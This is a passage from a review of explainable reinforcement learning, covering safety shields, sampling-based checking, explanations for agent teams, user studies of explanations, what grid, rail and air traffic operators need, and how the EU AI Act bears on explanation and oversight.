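where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. They then sort the states into four categories. The table applies their definitions to the treasure grid with a threshold of 1 per cent.

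| State | Risk of the safest move | Risk of the most dangerous move | Category | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 0% | 0% | Safe | All |
| C2 | 0% | 20% | Critical | All except right |
| D2 | 20% | 100% | Dangerous | Left or right |
| D1, D3 | Already in a pit | Already in a pit | Unsafe | None |

Every route to the large treasure leads through D2, so an agent with this shield cannot reach it. Its best option is the small treasure, for a return of 1 instead of 5.67. Anyone who finds this too cautious can see that the threshold would have to rise to 20 per cent to let the agent through D2.

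A real shield may cover thousands of states, which makes it as hard to read as a large policy. Rieder and colleagues therefore explain shields in stages with small decision trees. In their driving example, a first tree classifies the state as critical because an obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. A second shows that braking is the only action allowed because the distance is less than 5 metres. If the user asks why keeping the same speed is unsafe, the program displays the possible next states up to the collision. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield. They explain which actions the shield blocks, but not why the agent prefers one of the remaining actions.

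### Checking by sampling

Statistical model checking replaces the calculation with sampled episodes, so it works with any agent that can run in a simulator. It gives an answer with a level of confidence instead of an exact probability. Suppose a tester wants to be 95 per cent confident that an agent falls into a pit in less than 1 per cent of episodes. If the true rate were 1 per cent or higher, the chance of seeing n episodes without a fall would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. The tester needs 299 episodes in a row without a fall. For a limit of one in 100,000, the number rises to about 300,000.

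Saulières lists the tool TraceVis, which combines this kind of check with visualisations of a neural network's behaviour. He suggests checking other properties besides performance, such as how often an agent uses an action that the user considers dangerous or costly. This would be a practical way to test a claim in an explanation. For example, a tester can confirm or refute "the agent falls into a pit in less than 1 per cent of episodes", which is more precise than "the agent avoids pits".

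A calculated guarantee holds only for the model, so if the model omits the fact that D2 is slippery, the shield will let the agent move into danger. Sampled results are likewise limited to the simulator and starting states the tester used. An agent that passes on layouts with two pits may fail on layouts with three.

### Requests to a team of agents

In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) use model checking to answer questions about several trained agents at once. In their example, three robots must put out a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. After seeing a summary of what the robots normally do, a user might ask why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone.

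The program first builds a simplified model from recorded episodes. Each state in this model lists only which robot has completed which task, and the program knows when that happens because the robots receive a reward for it. It counts how often one state follows another to estimate the probabilities. It then translates the request into a formula,

P>0 [ eventually (obstacle by I and II, and then eventually fire by II) ],

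which is true if the model contains at least one path with these events in this order. If it does, the program answers that the request is feasible. If not, the program runs more episodes, starting from states where the robots have already fulfilled part of the request, and checks again. Only then does it conclude that the policy never does what the user asked about.

The program explains a refusal by comparing the states in which the robots completed the disputed task with the other states, then deriving a short condition for completing the task, such as that two robots have to cooperate. The checks took seconds with up to nine agents. In a user study, people answered significantly more questions correctly with these explanations than with those from a version of an earlier method for single agents, and rated them higher.

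Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is only highly likely to be correct, because the sample of episodes may be incomplete. A positive answer could also be wrong in principle, because the model combines all situations with the same completed tasks into one state. A path through the model may therefore join parts of different episodes that could never follow each other.

The explanations also describe what happened in the sampled episodes, which may not be what the task requires. If the policy always sends two robots to the fire, we can't tell from the data whether one would have been enough. "The fire needs two robots" might then describe this team's habit rather than a requirement of the task. An experimenter could test this by placing a single robot at the fire and making it try to put the fire out.

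### Finding the states where a policy goes wrong

Planning research has also produced ways to search for an agent's mistakes without waiting for a user to notice them. Saulières describes work by Steinmetz and colleagues (2022), who define a bug as a state from which the agent does worse than the best possible plan. From such a state, the agent may reach the goal at a higher cost than necessary, or fail to reach it when it could have.

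In the treasure grid, an agent that goes left at B2 has a bug there, because it gets 1 when it could get 5.67 on average. This definition is more useful than a low score alone, since an agent may do badly because it started in a hopeless position or had bad luck at D2.

Nobody knows the best possible result for most large problems, but metamorphic testing can still find mistakes by comparing an agent's results on two related problems. For example, removing a pit from the grid can't lower the best achievable return, so an agent that averages 5.67 with the pit and 1 without it must be making a mistake in the easier version. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies this approach to embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space.

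A list of bugs shows where an agent fails, but not why. Researchers could still use it to improve how they evaluate explanations, by asking people to predict the agent's actions in states where it is known to choose badly. People who rely on common sense would predict poorly there, so better predictions from people given explanations would be more convincing evidence that the explanations help.

### Supplying the missing symbols and model

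Most of these methods depend on named facts and a model of what actions do. An agent that learned from screen images may have neither. Sreedharan and colleagues tackled this problem in 2022 for agents whose internal representations people can't read. As Boggess and colleagues summarise the method, the user proposes an alternative sequence of actions and, if it fails, the program tries actions in many sampled states to find which precondition was missing. It might report that the agent could not open a door because it had no key. The method needs many samples, and somebody still has to name facts such as having a key.

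Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) explain an agent's behaviour by searching for a series of changes to its environment that would make its best policy match what the user expected. In the treasure grid, a user who expected the agent to go left could learn that left would be the better choice if more than about 58 per cent of moves from D2 ended in a pit. A user who had overestimated the danger would then see the mistake. But the method has to retrain the agent after each change, which takes a lot of computation for anything larger than a small grid.

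A partial model can be enough for a narrow purpose. The shield that Rieder and colleagues explain needs a model only of what affects safety, such as speeds and distances, while the agent can learn everything else by trial and error. Their explanations require nothing beyond what the shield already uses. But a person still has to write this model and define what counts as a violation.

Designers can also build the symbols into the agent. Saulières mentions three systems, published between 2019 and 2022, in which a planner chooses a sequence of named sub-tasks and a separate learned policy carries out each one. A user can ask a robot built this way why it fetches a key before going to the door, and the planner's model contains the answer. If the robot keeps dropping the key, the user can't find the reason in that model, because a neural network controls the grip.

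## What do people who work with these agents need from explanations?

Whether an explanation is good depends on the decision it has to support. If a robot keeps dropping a key, its developer has to find out what is wrong with the grip, while someone working beside it only needs to know whether to fetch the key themselves. Gyevnar and Towers point out that an explanation designed for debugging may not help an end user decide how far to trust an agent.

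| Who | Decision | What the explanation has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release the agent, and what to change if not | The cause of a fault |
| Operator | Whether to accept, change or reject a recommendation | Its likely effects, and signs that it may be wrong |
| Teammate | What to do next | What the agent is about to do |
| Affected person | Whether to accept or contest a decision | The main reasons, and the agent's part in it |
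| Regulator or investigator | Whether to allow the system, or what caused an accident | A way to trace decisions back to their causes |

Tests of explanations for developers, such as finding planted faults, are better established than tests for people who work with an agent while it runs. Gyevnar and Towers divide people's work with agents into oversight (a person watches or instructs the agent), support (the person does the task and the agent helps) and cooperation (both act in the same environment).

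They suggest measuring task completion, conflict between agents, and time taken. Task completion, the quantity or quality of the work the team gets done, is usually easy to score, but a team may do well without any explanation. Conflict includes misunderstandings, two agents attempting the same sub-task, and agents getting in each other's way. It is a problem in real teams but difficult to measure. Time taken is simple to record but noisy, and a fast team isn't necessarily effective. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues note in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that explanations can slow people down while making them more accurate. If people use explanations as a safety check, they take longer to approve each decision but should prevent more errors.

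### Chess puzzles with a hint

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, tested whether saliency maps help people solve chess puzzles. They had developed SARFA, which removes one piece at a time and recalculates the value of every legal move. The score of a piece is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D).

To get Δp, the program converts the values of all moves into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much the chosen move's share falls when the piece is removed. D measures how much the shares of the other moves change relative to each other. If Δp is 0.6 and D is 0.25, the piece scores 0.69. With the same Δp and a D of 4, it scores 0.3, because removing the piece mostly affects moves other than the chosen one. A queen that makes every move equally better scores near zero, whereas older methods mark it as important.

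Forty chess players of intermediate to strong club level received 15 puzzles, each with one of three kinds of map or no map. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of the players.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

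SARFA's maps helped players, but the maps from both older methods were worse than no map. (The paper's text describes the maps from Iyer's method as marginally better than none, but its own figures contradict this.) Greydanus's method often confused players by highlighting pieces that had nothing to do with the tactic. It also failed the sanity check on Atari agents. SARFA's maps did no better than chance in the Ms. Pacman study, but they suit a puzzle with one correct move because they show which pieces are behind a particular move.

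The study measures how well the map works as a hint. Showing players Stockfish's move instead would presumably have brought the score close to 100 per cent. Stockfish should also find the right move in puzzles of this level, so players had little reason to reject its advice.

### Building a house with a robot

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) had a person and a simulated robot work together in Minecraft to build a house from 89 parts as fast as possible. The robot could gather materials and craft some parts, but only the person could build. Small decision trees, each with four endpoints, controlled the robot. One tree estimated what the person was doing, and another used this estimate to choose the robot's action. The researchers wrote the trees by hand, so the robot was not a trained agent. But because people saw the same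 trees that controlled the robot, any drawback came from reading the explanation, not from errors in it.

In one experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. They saw either no explanation, a short phrase giving the trees' current output, or the trees themselves with the active path highlighted. Both explanations improved people's understanding of how the robot made decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do.

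In the other experiment, 30 people played. Each built the house alone, then three times with the robot, once with each kind of explanation. They believed they were working with three different robots. The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the other 13 novices. All 30 had at least 20 hours' experience with the game.

Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the trees. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guesses about them than when it showed only how the robot chose its actions. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already anticipate a robot designed to be helpful, so reading the explanations took more time than it saved. Both groups still rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent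 and a better teammate than the robot without explanations.

The trees helped people predict the robot while watching it but didn't make them faster while building. This fits a study about meals, in which Buçinca and colleagues found that a prediction task didn't reveal which explanation would help people make their own decisions. The robot study's difference between novices and experts is less certain, because the researchers divided a small group after seeing its building times.

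### Following the agent only when it is right

Neither study shows whether explanations help people notice bad advice. Appropriate reliance means following the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 recommendations are right, and overruling a wrong one always leads to the right decision, while overruling a right one leads to a wrong one.

| Operator | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overruled | Correct decisions |
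|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules one recommendation in five at random | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 74 |
| Follows everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
| Usually recognises wrong advice | 86 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 94 |

An explanation that only makes the agent more persuasive could make the first operator behave like the second. Task completion would rise from 74 to 90, but the operator would no longer catch any errors. A study therefore has to report the two shares separately and include enough wrong advice to measure the second share. Twenty recommendations from this agent would be too few, because only about two would be wrong.

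In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe how, in a power grid emergency, an operator who trusts the AI too much might not relieve an overloaded line by hand, and the failure could spread. Too little trust wastes a useful system. Wachowiak and colleagues add that trust should fall when an explanation shows that the agent was right for the wrong reasons.

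In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some of them had a system that recommended procedures using reinforcement learning and expert knowledge. The system improved performance and reduced workload. The researchers also report greater awareness of the situation in the abstract, but in the introduction they warn of possible over-reliance and reduced awareness. The study compared having the whole system with not having it, so it doesn't show what any explanation contributed.

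### What control rooms ask for

Mussi and colleagues belong to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. They worked with grid companies from France and the Netherlands, the German and Swiss railways, and Portugal's air traffic service to determine what operators need.

Time is the most basic constraint. An operator has to decide early enough for the action to take effect before the deadline. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:20 and rerouting the power takes 12 minutes, the operator has to decide by 14:08, and has to receive and read any explanation before then. Rail controllers may have only minutes after an accident, while air traffic supervisors can plan some changes an hour or two ahead.

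Operators must also weigh conflicting aims, such as the punctuality of different trains, using uncertain forecasts of weather and demand. They already divide their attention between many screens and tools, so Mussi and colleagues want AI to reduce the demand on their attention. Mussi and colleagues argue that simple explanations require blind trust, and that operators should be able to explore the options and test their own ideas. These requirements come from organisations that know the work, but the researchers don't test whether explanations that meet them lead to better decisions.

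GridOptions, a tool from the Dutch grid operator TenneT, already presents evidence for and against several ways of reconfiguring the grid, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid. They say this design makes operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little, but give no figures. GridOptions finds its options by mathematical optimisation, not reinforcement learning. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool covers only eight substations and is too slow for anything except day-ahead planning. The learned assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*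 (2023) can produce recommendations in less than three seconds. It shows their projected effects and leaves the decision to the operator.

The most informative trials with working professionals come from a European air traffic project called TAPAS. Valle, Lema and colleagues had Spanish air traffic staff use reinforcement learning systems in two realistic three-day simulations (*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*).

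In one case, staff planned the next day's air traffic. Each flight was an agent that could add up to ten minutes to its own delay at every step, and a decision tree trained to imitate the agents supplied reasons for and against each decision. Staff found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access. They said they would not consult the step-by-step detail at work, though it would probably be useful for training and certification. The system explained individual flights, but staff wanted to see the effects on each sector of airspace, with totals such as the delay saved.

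In the other, controllers had to keep aircraft apart. The system looked ten minutes ahead and updated its advice every 30 seconds. Because time was short, the researchers left out explanations of how the network decides and showed a table of conflicts and ranked solutions. Controllers wanted even less: which aircraft were involved, how soon the conflict would occur, how close the aircraft would come, the best solution, and when to return to the flight plan. They preferred to see one solution by default and look up others if necessary. GridOptions shows several solutions at once, but its users are planning for the next day.

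Valle and colleagues concluded that seeing the effect of a solution before deciding was more valuable than an explanation, and that trust comes mainly from experience. Planning staff already trust an algorithm that allocates delays without explaining them, because it works. However, experience with ordinary traffic is little help in a rare situation, when the operator most needs to know whether the advice still holds.

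In the trials, controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with as long as these resolved the conflict, which may have been reasonable because a conflict can have several good solutions. When the researchers made the system malfunction while it was acting on its own, the controllers noticed every time and took over. But they were well-trained professionals, and they expected that years of only monitoring a system would erode this ability. The researchers relied on observation, questionnaires and discussions, and had no comparison group working without the explanations, so the results are good evidence of what staff want but not of which explanations improve their decisions.

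Evidence from medicine is further from practice, since the work on sepsis and depression relied on a simulator and past records.

### The interface is part of the test

At first, the air traffic controllers saw the system's advice on a separate screen. The researchers later moved it to the radar screen, which the controllers found very useful because looking away from the radar is risky. If a different group had used each version, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of the advice's location for a difference between explanation methods.

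A study can separate the effect of an explanation method from the effect of its presentation by changing only one of them. Puri and colleagues showed every map on the same kind of chessboard and changed how they calculated it, so the differences came from the method. To test presentation, Paleja and colleagues kept the robot's policy the same and changed how much of it people saw. A study that compares a new method in a polished interface with an old one in a plain interface can't show whether the method or the interface made people do better.

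The air traffic staff wanted to hide information they didn't need and to trace a summary back to the individual flights behind it. Mussi and colleagues recommend displays that show the limits within which any action is safe, so that an operator can compare a recommendation directly with those limits. AI4REALNET's interface includes warnings of likely failures, estimates of uncertainty and a dashboard for explanations (AI4REALNET, 2026). Robots can also point, gesture or flash lights, but Wachowiak and colleagues stress that they need to get a person's attention without interrupting the work.

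An interface also has to produce explanations quickly. *XRL-Bench* measured computing time on a desktop computer with a 16-core processor. In Lunar Lander, all seven methods took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation. In the basketball game, which has far more features, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took around 10 seconds.

A developer examining one decision can wait 10 seconds for an explanation. But at that speed, a controller's system would need 200 seconds to explain its advice for 20 aircraft one after another, and the advice would have changed six times by then. TabularSHAP takes 0.003 seconds per explanation, so all 20 would take 0.06 seconds. It is this fast partly because it explains the trees that imitate the network rather than the network itself. Methods that search for counterfactuals, such as RACCER, can take much longer than any of these.

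### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers several of these audiences. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard, override or stop it.

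Article 86 lets people demand a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make the decision, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone refused a loan could use this right, but a household that loses power because of an agent's decision could not, because the article excludes critical infrastructure. None of the three articles prescribes a particular explanation method or a minimum score.

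An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The sections containing Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The earlier date covers critical infrastructure (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*). Article 86 is in a different chapter, which originally applied from 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are among those postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

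*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) reports that guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes explanations for developers, for end users during operation, and for governance and maintenance afterwards. This matches what the Spanish staff said, which was that they wanted detail for training and certification but not while directing traffic.

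Mehmeti and colleagues' prototype doesn't clearly serve any of these groups. Its agent steers a single aircraft around a no-fly zone, and a bar chart shows how sensitive the agent's highest Q-value is to each input. A controller would need to know how close the aircraft will come to the zone, which the chart doesn't show. The chart could also mislead a developer. The zone is always in the same place, so the bars for its coordinates reflect how the network would respond to positions it never encountered in training. Mehmeti and colleagues nevertheless interpret high bars as showing that the agent is concentrating on avoiding the zone. They did not test the chart on controllers.

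### Which of these needs do evaluations measure?

| Need | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations in time | Computing times in *XRL-Bench*; solving and building times in Puri and colleagues and Paleja and colleagues | Operators working to a real deadline |
| Manageable workload | Ratings and body measurements in Abbas and colleagues | A control-room study that changes only the explanation |
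| Stated uncertainty | A feature of AI4REALNET's interface | A test of whether it improves decisions |
| Comparing alternatives | COViz videos for lay people; GridOptions in use | Measured effects on operators' choices |
| Asking questions | ASQ-IT, with students looking for a fault | Use during live operation |
| Appropriate reliance | Malfunction runs in Valle and colleagues | Separate scores for right and wrong advice |
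| Keeping skills | Controllers' own expectations | Studies lasting months or years |

The AI4REALNET project may fill some of these gaps. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, with procedures for measuring workload, trust and user experience. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two rounds of validation. The official report does not include results from operators.

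A reliance test would also come close to testing what Article 14 requires. An evaluator could give operators both right and wrong recommendations and count how often they override each kind in time. For Article 86, an evaluator could give people explanations of fair and faulty decisions and see which decisions they contest. None of the studies of reinforcement learning agents described here has tried this with people affected by an agent's decisions.
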